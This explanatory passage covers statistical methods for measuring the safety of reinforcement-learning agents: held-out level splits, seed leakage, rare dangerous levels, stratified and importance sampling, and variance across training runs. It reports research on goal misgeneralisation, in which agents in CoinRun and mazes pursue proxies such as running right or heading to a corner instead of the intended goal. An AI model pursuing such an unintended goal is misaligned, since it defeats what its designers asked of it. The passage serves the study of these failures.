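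The likely reason is that a bad decision takes longer to cause harm in CoinRun. In the gridworlds, lava is one step away from the bad decision. In CoinRun, a jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent cannot steer in mid-air, according to a post about the work by the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (2019). The group suspected that an ensemble acts incoherently because it follows different members at different moments, but did not test this explanation. The blocker would probably have struggled with jumps too, since it detects only moves that lead to disaster immediately, but Kenton and colleagues report no blocker for CoinRun.

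The CoinRun comparison is also weaker than it looks. At each number of training levels, the five single agents gave five measurements, but the ensemble combined all five agents and gave only one, so its result has no interval. If results vary as much between ensembles as between single agents, one new ensemble would differ significantly from the average of five agents only if it lay about three standard deviations away (2.78 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 3.0). "No significant gain" is therefore compatible with a moderate gain or a moderate loss. Training 25 agents and grouping them into five ensembles would have given an interval.

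Kenton and colleagues also used the ensemble to predict, on 1,000 unseen levels, whether the agent was about to fall into lava and should call a human. They based the predictions on the average and spread of the five agents' value estimates. For agents trained on 10 levels, adding the spread to the average improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels.

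### Safety cost in generated traffic

Driving simulators soon showed the same bias in a cumulative crash count. For *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020), Li, Peng and colleagues wrote a generator that joins curves, ramps, roundabouts and other pieces into random road networks and fills them with traffic. In the safety experiment, they put obstacles on the roads and let the agent keep driving after a crash, adding 1 to its cost for each crash. They varied the number of training scenes, tested the agents on scenes from other seeds, and repeated every experiment five times.

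They compared two training methods. One simply subtracts a penalty from the reward for each crash. The other, the Lagrangian method, solves

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[R − λ(C − d)],

where R and C are the reward and cost of an episode, d is the cost limit (here 3), and λ is the price of cost. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it once the cost is below. With few training scenes, both methods produced agents with a low cost in training and a high cost on new scenes. More training scenes brought the test cost down. The Lagrangian method roughly halved the test cost compared with the penalty, but it didn't remove the gap.

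The formula suggests that this happens because the algorithm computes C only from training scenes. Once an agent has memorised how to get through those scenes without crashing, its average cost is under the limit, λ falls, and training stops discouraging crashes, even if the agent would often crash in other scenes. Li and colleagues present the overfitting of safety as new, although Kenton and colleagues had reported it the year before.

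*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in a successor simulator, with a cost limit of 1, and found the same pattern. Both papers plot the costs without printing the values, so they are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. In MetaDrive's ordinary driving task, crashes on unseen scenes also became much rarer as the number of training scenes grew. However, more generated scenes did not improve driving on real roads recorded by the company Waymo, so the improvement was limited to roads like those in training.

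A safety score on unseen roads should be reported with the success rate on those roads, because a car that barely drives has few crashes. Among the methods that Li and colleagues tested in MetaDrive's safety task, agents that had learned by copying recorded human driving had the lowest average cost, 1.00 per episode, but they reached the destination in only 1% of episodes. The agents with the highest success rate, 80%, had a cost of 3.38.

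### Splitting the level seeds

Measuring the gap requires levels that were not used in training. If each seed always produces the same level, as in the 2020 driving simulator, the researcher can reserve separate seeds for each purpose. Seeds 0 to 199 could be for training, 10,000 to 10,999 for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and 20,000 to 20,999 for one final test. The second set is needed because choosing between agents can also overfit. A researcher who trains twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the lowest failure rate on the test levels has partly selected for luck on those levels, so that version will look safer than it is.

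Training and test seeds can differ and still load the same levels. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained agents in MetaDrive on a pool of 10,000 scenarios and requested scenarios 10,000 to 10,049 for the test. Their evaluation procedure divided each number by the size of the pool and kept the remainder, so a request for scenario 10,000 + i loaded training scenario i. They disclose this and limit their driving results to scenarios from the training pool. Such a leak matters more when the pool is small. One of their training runs contained at least 1,000 episodes, enough to visit roughly a tenth of the pool if it drew scenarios at random. With a pool of 200, the agent would have met practically every test scenario in training, most of them several times.

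If a share f of the supposedly new levels comes from the training set, the expected test result is

measured failure rate = (1 − f) × rate on new levels + f × rate on training levels.

If a mouse fails in 10% of new mazes and 1% of its training mazes, its measured failure rate is 5.5% when half of the test mazes come from the training set. When all of them do, the measured rate is 1%, the same as in training, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the mouse generalises perfectly. The confidence interval does not account for this overlap.

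When levels are small, training levels can leak into the test set even when the software works correctly. An open 5×5 grid with one mouse, one trap and one piece of cheese has 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 possible arrangements. If all are equally likely, a mouse trained on 1,000 random seeds has seen about 7% of them, so about 7% of fresh seeds will repeat a training level. To support a claim about levels the agent has never seen, the researcher has to remove these duplicates, as Reveron-Fonseca did. For a claim about all levels the generator can make, they belong in the test at their natural frequency.

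The reliable check is to save the layout the simulator loaded, rather than the seed requested, and compare the training and test layouts. This also shows what the seed controls. Tetteh and Fleming found that MetaDrive can draw new traffic at every reset even when the scenario number stays the same, so two episodes on one "level" may share only the road. In Bullet Safety-Gym, another simulator they used, requesting the same seed twice did not give the same starting position, so training and test levels cannot be split by seed.

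The training levels are a random sample, and a small sample may be unusually easy or dangerous. With the standard deviation of 0.15 between mazes from the earlier example, the average danger of ten training mazes has a standard error of 0.15/√10, or 4.7 percentage points, and the measured gap includes this error. Five mice trained on the same ten mazes all share the error, but giving each mouse its own ten mazes lowers it to 2.1 points without any extra training.

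## Dangerous situations that the level generator rarely produces

Held-out levels expose memorisation, but they come from the same generator as the training levels, so a situation that was rare in training is just as rare in the test. Ten thousand mazes can all have different walls and still have the cheese in the same corner. A mouse that fails whenever the cheese is elsewhere will score about as well on held-out levels as on training levels, so its generalisation gap will be close to zero.

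Let α be the share of the generator's levels that are of some dangerous kind, and β the share of such situations in the place where the agent will actually work. If the agent fails on a share a of ordinary levels and a share b of dangerous ones, a test on random levels understates its failure rate at work by

(β − α)(b − a).

Suppose dangerous situations make up 0.1% of the situations in the test (α) but 20% of those the agent meets at work (β). If the agent fails in 1% of ordinary situations (a) and 90% of dangerous ones (b), the test measures a failure rate of about 1.1%, while the true rate at work is 18.8%.

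### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure in CoinRun. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the generalisation gap. The levels varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

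"Get the coin", "go to the end wall" and "move right" all earn the same reward in such training levels. To distinguish the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent ran straight through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it, so "move right" describes its behaviour best. Unintended goals can also involve colour. In one of their mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line mostly preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

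They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents skipped the coin, and larger shares reduced it further. With 100,000 training levels, even 2% meant 2,000 levels with a randomly placed coin.

An agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, which can look like evidence that it learned the right goal. The paper therefore also plots how often a policy that cannot see the coin would miss it. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so they did not ignore it completely.

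The 2% figure does not apply to other games. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region of varying size in the upper right corner. Even when the region was small, most mazes had the cheese outside the exact corner. Yet the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, presumably because heading there still brought them close to the cheese.

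### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when rare levels can fail to correct an agent. They scale the return, which is the total reward of an episode with later rewards counting slightly less, to lie between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the unintended goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. ("At least one" allows for the mouse that runs over the cheese on its way to the corner.)

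Suppose that C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels after deployment, and that all other levels are non-distinguishing. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so the theory assumes only that it finds one whose average return V is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the unintended goal after deployment and satisfies both

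V(π; training) ≥ best V(training) − ε

and

V(π; deployment) < best V(deployment) − βC.

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the unintended goal on every level and loses more than C on each distinguishing level. By definition, it loses nothing on the other levels. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so it loses at most 1 on any distinguishing level, and its average loss in training is at most α × 1 ≤ ε. After deployment, a share β of levels are distinguishing, so its average loss is more than βC. With α = 0.1%, β = 100% and C = 0.8, a policy within 0.001 of a perfect training score would fall more than 0.8 short after deployment.

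The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments in three environments. Each puts a mouse in a 13×13 grid where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs one key per chest and is rewarded only for opening chests, so collecting spare keys wastes time.

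| Environment | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

They trained agents on mixes of the two kinds of level in which 0.001% to 10% were distinguishing levels, added 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. When the share was below the value in the last column, agents trained on randomly sampled levels did badly. These agents still did well on ordinary levels, and on the distinguishing levels they reached plenty of corners and collected plenty of dishes and keys, so they had the skill but were using it for the wrong goal.

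An agent can train on thousands of levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one and still learn the wrong goal. A training run of 200 million steps, in batches of 256 levels with 128 steps each, covers about 1.6 million levels. In Cheese in the Corner, when the cheese was placed at random in 1% of levels, the mouse trained on roughly 15,000 such levels and still learned to go to the corner.

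The thresholds depend on details that have little to do with safety. In Cheese on a Dish, the network received the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When it received each position once, random sampling worked fairly well even at small shares. Longer training also helped a little. At a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to match most of the alternative methods. Developers therefore have to find a safe percentage by testing rather than looking one up.

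### Training on high-regret levels

Those alternative methods choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the current policy's return. For a corner-seeking mouse, regret is close to zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it is elsewhere. A search for high-regret levels will therefore find distinguishing levels without anyone having to specify the unintended goal.

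Theorem 2 gives the guarantee for an ideal version. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the same levels. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle be optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and its average regret can't exceed that. The guarantee can be weaker for agents that see only part of the level.

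Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical versions. One stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the changed levels that have high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, every version worked at a share of 1%, where random sampling failed. ACCEL with exactly computed regret did well in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 0.001%.

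Selection cannot promote a level that never appears, so the weaker versions also failed when the share of distinguishing levels was very small. ACCEL's changes could move walls but could not move the cheese relative to the corner, so at a share of zero it had no distinguishing levels to select. It succeeded even at zero when its changes could also create such levels.

Computing exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers found by solving each maze with a graph algorithm. Most tasks have no such solver, so the highest return the agent has got on that level is used instead. This worked poorly in Keys and Chests. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high return by luck, its estimated regret stays low, and the program passes over the levels it should pick. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling.

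All of this also assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels. If the designers never thought about cheese outside the corner, they may not have defined the reward properly for those levels.

### Test sets without a single dangerous level

A test set of M random levels contains no level of a kind with frequency α with probability

(1 − α)^M.

| Share of dangerous levels | 256 test levels | 1,000 | 10,000 |
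| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 77% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested on 256 levels, all of them distinguishing levels. If they had drawn those 256 from a training mix with 0.1% distinguishing levels, they would have had a 77% chance of drawing none.

Larger random test sets contain dangerous levels, but these levels have little effect on the average score. If they make up 0.1% of the total, failing all of them lowers an agent's average by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent's score varies between levels with a standard deviation of 0.15, it would take 90,000 levels for a loss of 0.001 to equal two standard errors, and the researcher would also need to know what the average should have been. Averaging over only the worst levels doesn't help if the set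 contains no dangerous ones.

### Naming what varies

To test an agent on dangerous levels deliberately, a researcher has to be able to specify what a level contains. Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks such as Procgen for not allowing this. When the seed is the only control, a researcher can vary only the number of training levels. If the score drops on new levels, the cause might be more enemies, wider gaps or a coin in an unusual place, and the researcher can't tell which without labelling the generated levels or taking the generator apart.

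Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) built C-Procgen, a version of Procgen that lets researchers control more than 200 settings across the 16 games, including maze size, the agent's speed and the variety of obstacles. It can also report the settings that the generator drew for each episode. They show that Procgen's own difficulty control is crude, because some "easy" levels are harder than some "hard" ones. The added control makes each simulation step about 10% slower. They acknowledge that they supply no standard test protocol and that studies using different settings become hard to compare.

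With named factors, a researcher can link two of them in training and separate them in the test. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains with varying friction at normal gravity and with varying gravity at normal friction, and then has to cope with both being unusual at once. Cheese on a Dish uses a stricter version of this design. In training, the cheese and the dish each appear all over the maze, but always together except in the distinguishing levels.

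Changing one factor while holding the rest fixed also shows where an agent fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 copies of one maze with the same walls and starting position and moved only the cheese. Some agents that handled most positions failed when the cheese was on particular squares. The results come from one training run per setting in one maze, so they illustrate these failures but don't establish how common they are.

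"Cheese away from the corner" is also too coarse a category. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with the cheese in the top right 5×5 region. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese in 71.4%. A simple statistical model predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The model used the distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the cheese to the point of decision. The agent's failure rate thus depends on how far away the test generator tends to put the cheese, and a report should break it down by distance.

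*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a problem of predicting what an agent will do in unfamiliar environments from how it was trained. It covers more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 environments outside the training distribution.

### Quotas and weights

Once a program can recognise a dangerous level, the researcher can set a quota for each kind of level, a method known as stratified sampling. If the generator can't produce a kind on request, the researcher can generate levels from many seeds and keep the ones that match. Collecting 100 levels of a kind that appears 0.1% of the time takes about 100,000 seeds, but the agent has to play only those 100 levels.

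Let w_h be the share of kind h in the distribution that the claim is about, p_h the measured failure rate on that kind, and n_h the number of levels tested. For one agent that plays each level once, the overall failure rate and its squared standard error are

p = Σ w_h p_h and Σ w_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h.

The agent that fails on 1% of ordinary levels and 90% of dangerous ones could be tested on 156 ordinary and 100 dangerous levels instead of 256 random ones. The standard error of its overall failure rate on the generator's levels would rise only from 0.65 to 0.80 percentage points, and the researcher would learn that it fails on about 90% of dangerous levels, with a standard error of 3 points. If 20% of situations in deployment will be dangerous, reweighting the same results gives an overall failure rate of 18.8%, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

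Forgetting the weights produces an error in the other direction. The unweighted failure rate on those 256 levels is about 36%, which is neither the rate across the generator's normal output nor the rate in the workplace. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a review, criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a driving benchmark, for adding up failures from ordinary and critical test cases without explaining how their numbers relate to real-world frequencies. It also warns against counting failures in near-identical scenarios separately.

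The weights are often unknown. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) analyzes a suite of 1,600 synthetic driving scenarios that deliberately gives extra weight to bad weather (1.4 times the weight), city roads (1.3), night driving (1.25), heavy traffic (1.2) and low speeds (1.15). Together, these factors multiply the weight of a scenario with all five conditions by about 3.1, relative to one with none. The paper compares the suite with a range of plausible real distributions, because a limited sample of real driving is not enough to identify a single one. A safety report can similarly give the failure rate for each kind of level and the overall rate under several weightings.

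Some safety tests do not need to average results across situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) checks whether a car can avoid every avoidable collision in a given type of situation. Its test cases therefore do not follow real-world frequencies, so its results are not crash rates.

Someone has to identify a dangerous kind of situation before setting a quota for it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to find dangerous situations by predicting f(x), the chance that an agent fails from a starting situation x. The finished agent failed too rarely for the network to learn from, so they used failures from earlier in the agent's training, when it was worse. They then sampled situations in proportion to p(x)√f(x), where p(x) is the original probability, and weighted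 each failure by p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the new probability. The weights keep the estimated failure rate unbiased as long as q(x) is above zero wherever failures can occur. The square root comes from minimising the estimate's variance, which depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x).

In one test, a simulated car drove on generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, random testing needed 11,000 episodes and the paper's method needed 750. For a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes, the same accuracy took 510,000 episodes with random testing and 15,000 with the paper's method.

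The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. If the network badly underestimates the danger of a situation, a limited sample will often miss that situation, and the estimated failure rate will be too low. The weights also cannot help with levels the generator never produces, because p(x) is zero for them.

### Levels that no agent can solve

Random generators also make impossible levels, and searching for low scores finds these first. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected training levels for low return instead of high regret, walls blocked the way to the cheese in about 80% of the stored Cheese in the Corner levels in most settings, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. The agents trained this way performed badly everywhere.

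Unsolvable levels can hide a failure in a test. Only about 7% of the distinguishing levels in that environment are unsolvable, because walls block a corner more easily than an interior square. A perfect mouse would therefore reach the cheese in 82% of ordinary levels and 93% of distinguishing ones. A mouse that reached it in 82% of both would appear to have no problem with moved cheese, but it would fail about 12% of the solvable distinguishing levels. Removing unsolvable levels makes the two rates comparable, and in a maze this takes only a shortest-path search.

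Testers must decide whether to remove a level by examining the level itself, because dropping every level that no tested agent solved would also drop those that are hard but possible. In a safety test, "impossible" must mean that harm is unavoidable, as in the driving assessment, which leaves out cases where a collision cannot be avoided. A maze with a trap in the only corridor to the cheese should stay in the test, because the mouse can stay safe by giving up the cheese, and it is useful to know whether it does.

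### Hand-built levels and the case for random ones

If α is zero, random levels will never include the situation, however many are generated, so somebody has to build it by hand. Justesen and colleagues wrote a level generator for Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers. Agents trained on generated levels of rising difficulty won 57% of the hardest generated test levels but none of the five hand-made ones. One of those five has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces.

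To see how far the hand-made levels were from the generated ones, Justesen and colleagues reduced 1,000 generated levels per game to two dimensions and grouped them by similarity. The Frogs level with the river was the most distant outlier. The other four hand-made Frogs levels lay near one of the generated groups, but the agents lost those too, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. In Solarfox, a game about collecting gems, agents did about as well on the hand-made levels as on generated ones. A plot like this can suggest which situations a generator leaves out, but agents still have to be tested in those situations to see how they perform.

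Results on five hand-built levels hold only for those five, as with any hand-picked set. They contain only dangers that the designer thought of, and developers can train on the levels once they are public.

Random generation covers some of the remaining situations, including combinations that nobody would have written down. Justesen and colleagues' generators can make between about 10⁸ and 10²⁴ different levels per game, depending on difficulty. Kirk and colleagues conclude that future benchmarks will need some random generation for variety, and recommend combining it with factors that the researcher controls. They point to MiniHack, in which a researcher can specify a level exactly or leave any part of it to the generator. In the mouse example, the researcher would fix the distance between the cheese and the corner in each quota and let the generator place the walls.

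## How much a safety result changes when the agent is trained again

Even a well-chosen set of dangerous levels tests only the agents that researchers happened to train. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. If its designers had wanted it to collect lines, it had learned the wrong goal.

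The 95% interval for that share runs from about 82% to 94%, using Wilson's formula, which suits shares near 0 or 1 better than the simple formula. The interval shows how the share might have differed with another 102 mazes. It would be the same even if a retrained agent would have chosen the line nearly every time, because n counts mazes and the calculation leaves out the run term of the variance formula. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several training seeds, but they give no spread between runs alongside the 89%. Repeating the training many times would have taken a lot of computing time, since one run took about 40 hours on a graphics processor (GPU).

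### A thousand agents, one change

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, made the experiment fast enough to repeat many times. They shrank the mazes to 5×5 squares, removed dead ends so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and redrew the objects in pure colours. Training time fell from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. Within each experiment they changed only the training seed, and every agent played the same 1,000 held-out mazes. An agent's measured preference therefore has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so large differences between agents cannot come from sampling error in the test.

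They also found a flaw in the original experiment. The software shrinks each picture from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. If the two disappear independently, an agent that has no preference and heads for whatever it can see would pick the gem about 65% of the time. The 89% still suggests a preference for the gem, but a weaker one than it seems.

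In the simplified mazes, an agent's preference is the share of episodes in which it touches one object before the other. An agent heading for a yellow line touched an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek count 80% as a full preference. They also recorded how many steps each agent took, to distinguish agents with a different goal from agents that had stopped working. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random one needs about 96.

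| Trained to reach | Choice in the test | What 100 retrained agents did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow line, textured background | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, several had no preference |
| Yellow line, textured background | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line, textured background | Blue line or yellow gem | Some lost much of their ability to navigate |
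| Yellow line, black background | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, many without a strong preference |
| Red line, black background | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

The first row mostly confirms the original result, but the second undermines the general conclusion that agents prefer colour to shape. With a green line instead of the red one, a researcher who trained a single agent could have concluded either that agents follow shape or that they follow colour, depending on the seed.

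Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace most of this to how the network receives colour. Each picture is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can use either the red or the green grid to find a yellow line and earn the full reward. An agent that learned to use the red grid has trouble detecting a green line, so it goes for the yellow gem. An agent that learned to use the green grid can detect both objects and prefers the line. The first agent seems to choose by colour and the second by shape, although the main difference may be which grid they use.

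The background textures differ in brightness across the three grids, which probably explains why so few agents chose the red line. On plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines looked much more alike.

This explanation is incomplete. It implies that an agent's preference for a green line over a red one should predict how strongly it prefers the yellow gem to the red line, but the first preference accounts for only 56% of the variance between agents in the second. The last row of the table is a bigger problem. A red line on a black background appears in only one grid, so those agents had no choice of grid to make, yet they still split about evenly between the yellow line and the red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

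### One agent in 512

In their largest experiment, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored blue. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

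If a share q of training runs produces some unusual behaviour, the chance that K runs include at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)^K.

For q = 1/512, five runs have about a 1% chance of including one and 20 runs about a 4% chance. A 95% chance takes about 1,500 runs, which would need 1,000 GPU hours in the simplified maze and about 61,000 in the original. Even with 512 runs, Ramanauskas and Şimşek would have missed such an agent more than a third of the time. (How little a set of runs without any unsafe agent proves is the subject of a later section.)

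The figure of one in 512 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also found their outliers by searching 22 measurements per agent for anything odd, which will nearly always turn up something. One oddity was an agent that slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which they dismiss as almost surely a statistical artefact. The agent that chose the white gem is different, because it had a strong preference, measured precisely over 1,000 mazes. It proves that such agents exist, but one case can't establish how common they are.

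All these results come from toy mazes in which nothing harmful can happen, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn anything general. Each training seed also sets both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the experiments don't show which of the two produced a given preference. This hardly matters for a claim about the training method, since repeating the training with a new seed changes both. It does matter for finding a remedy, because more training mazes would help only if the mazes are responsible. Researchers could separate the two effects by using separate seeds, as Reveron-Fonseca did for maps and training. They could train agents with every combination of, say, ten weight seeds and ten maze seeds, and compare the variance due to each.

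### How many runs are enough?

To measure how much results vary between training runs, Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe-learning methods and PPO, which ignores safety costs, 20 times each on the easiest version of every task in their CRAX benchmark. The eight tasks include steering around hazards and making a simulated humanoid walk below a speed limit. With two runs, half the width of the 95% interval for the average final score was about 90% of that average. It fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five.

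Much of the fall in half-width comes from the multiplier t, which is 12.7 for two runs, 4.30 for three and 2.78 for five. If scores follow a bell curve, the figures for three and five runs both imply about the same standard deviation between runs, almost 20% of the average. Ten runs should then give a half-width of about 13%, and 20 runs about 9%. By this calculation, going from five runs to 20 would more than halve the interval, although Tomilin and colleagues describe the gains after five as small. Their main results use ten runs and have a half-width of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

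On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three runs gave similar results and later ones differed. Normally distributed noise is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce this only about 3% or 4% of the time for a given method and score, and here it happened to averages over eight methods. Occasional failed runs are a more plausible explanation. Tomilin and colleagues report that on the hardest tasks an agent sometimes fails to learn anything useful. These failures resemble the rare bad runs in PuddleWorld.

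The three percentages are averages over reward and safety cost together, so they don't give the uncertainty of a safety result. The detailed results list average costs without a spread. Safety cost could be steadier than reward, because several of the methods push it towards the limit of 25. But when costs are that close to the limit, tiny differences determine which methods pass. On the Point Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest reward but counted as unsafe because its average cost was 25.1. The Lagrangian method won with a cost of 24.9. A half-width of 5% would be more than one unit of cost, several times the difference between the two methods' costs.

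On another task, Point Push, the Lagrangian method had an average cost of 17.6 over ten runs, well under the limit. In a separate experiment with the same listed settings, three runs averaged 25.2, just over the limit. Something besides the seeds may also have changed, because on a third task all five methods earned less reward in the second experiment than in the main results.

### The spread in safety cost

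Tetteh and Fleming list the cost of every run, so the figure missing from CRAX can be calculated for the driving simulator MetaDrive. They trained ten agents with the Lagrangian method in dense traffic, again with a cost limit of 25, and tested each on the same 50 scenarios. The average cost per episode was 150, but individual agents ranged from 57 to 357. With ten runs, the half-width of the 95% interval is 41% of the average. In CRAX, the combined figure for reward and cost was already that low with three runs. A researcher who used the CRAX percentages to choose the number of runs would have trained far too few agents for this task.

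They also report a catastrophe rate, the share of episodes in which the cost exceeds 100. It ranged from 14% to 60% across the ten agents and averaged 31.6%. Someone who trained only one agent could have published any of the ten rates as the method's result.

The standard deviation of these rates is 13 percentage points. By the usual formula for a proportion, the small number of test scenarios would by itself produce a standard deviation of at most 6.6 points. Since variances add, the standard deviation between agents is at least √(13² − 6.6²), or about 11 points, compared with 5 points in the earlier example with five mice. Estimating the average catastrophe rate on these 50 scenarios to within ±5 points would take about 28 training runs, or about 130 GPU hours at just under five hours per run.

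Computing time is a weaker excuse for training only a few agents when the simulator is faster. A PPO run on one of the CRAX tasks takes 13 minutes, so 20 runs take less than five hours.

### The same seeds, different agents

Training again with the same seed does not always produce the same agent. Tetteh and Fleming tested a modified Lagrangian method that adds a small bonus to the reward based on how well an image of the scene matches descriptions of safe driving, as scored by the image-and-text model CLIP. They trained five agents with this method on a simulated racetrack with barriers, and later trained five more with the same seeds and settings. The table gives the average safety cost over the last ten rounds of training.

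| Training seed | First time | Second time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 16.1 | 21.6 |
| 123 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| 456 | 32.6 | 12.1 |
| 789 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 17.4 | 12.7 |
| Average | 22.5 | 17.9 |

With a cost limit of 25, seed 456 produced an unsafe agent the first time and one of the two safest of all ten agents the second time. Four of the five agents met the limit in the first set, and all five met it in the second. If only the last round counts, the first set did better, with four agents meeting the limit compared with three in the second. On an easier version of the track, four of the five repeated pairs differed in cost by more than a factor of two at some point in training. None of the cars completed a single stage of the harder track, and their costs were low largely because they hardly moved, so these results are evidence about repeatability and not about safe driving.

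Retraining also changed the results of the MetaDrive experiments. Tetteh and Fleming repeated four dense-traffic training runs of the modified method with the same seeds, and the combined catastrophe rate changed by 11.5 percentage points, rising from 23.0% to 34.5%, as their tables imply. The ordinary Lagrangian method had a rate of 30.5% on those seeds, so the modification appears to make driving safer in the first set of runs and more dangerous in the second. Over ten seeds, the modified method's rate was 12.2 points lower than the ordinary method's, with an interval from 3.2 to 21.8 points. Tetteh and Fleming therefore treat the direction of the effect as detectable but its size as imprecise.

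In MetaDrive, the random traffic during training is probably part of the explanation. No cause was identified for the racetrack, but rounding is one possibility. The cluster contained different models of GPU, which can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different last digits. Training can magnify these differences until the agents behave differently. This variation between runs is avoidable in simple environments, since Reveron-Fonseca's repeated runs had identical weights.

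When training is not exactly repeatable, a researcher cannot check a suspicious result by running its seed again. Suppose the agent from seed 456 looks dangerous, and a second run with the same seed looks fine. Both are legitimate results of the training method, so the second run does not show that the first was a glitch. Replacing bad runs while keeping good ones makes the method look safer than it is.

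### Same training reward, different behaviour

Machine-learning researchers call the underlying problem underspecification. A network can learn many rules that fit the training situations equally well, and the training reward doesn't determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues point out that their CoinRun and maze environments are underspecified in this way.

The problem extends beyond reinforcement learning. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe work by D'Amour and colleagues (2022), who retrained models in several fields with new random seeds. The retrained models performed equally well on the ordinary test set but differently on data unlike the training data. They also cite Sellam and colleagues (2021), who found something similar in language models, including visible outliers on a measure of gender bias. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider experiments like their own infeasible for the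 largest AI models, which developers usually train only once.

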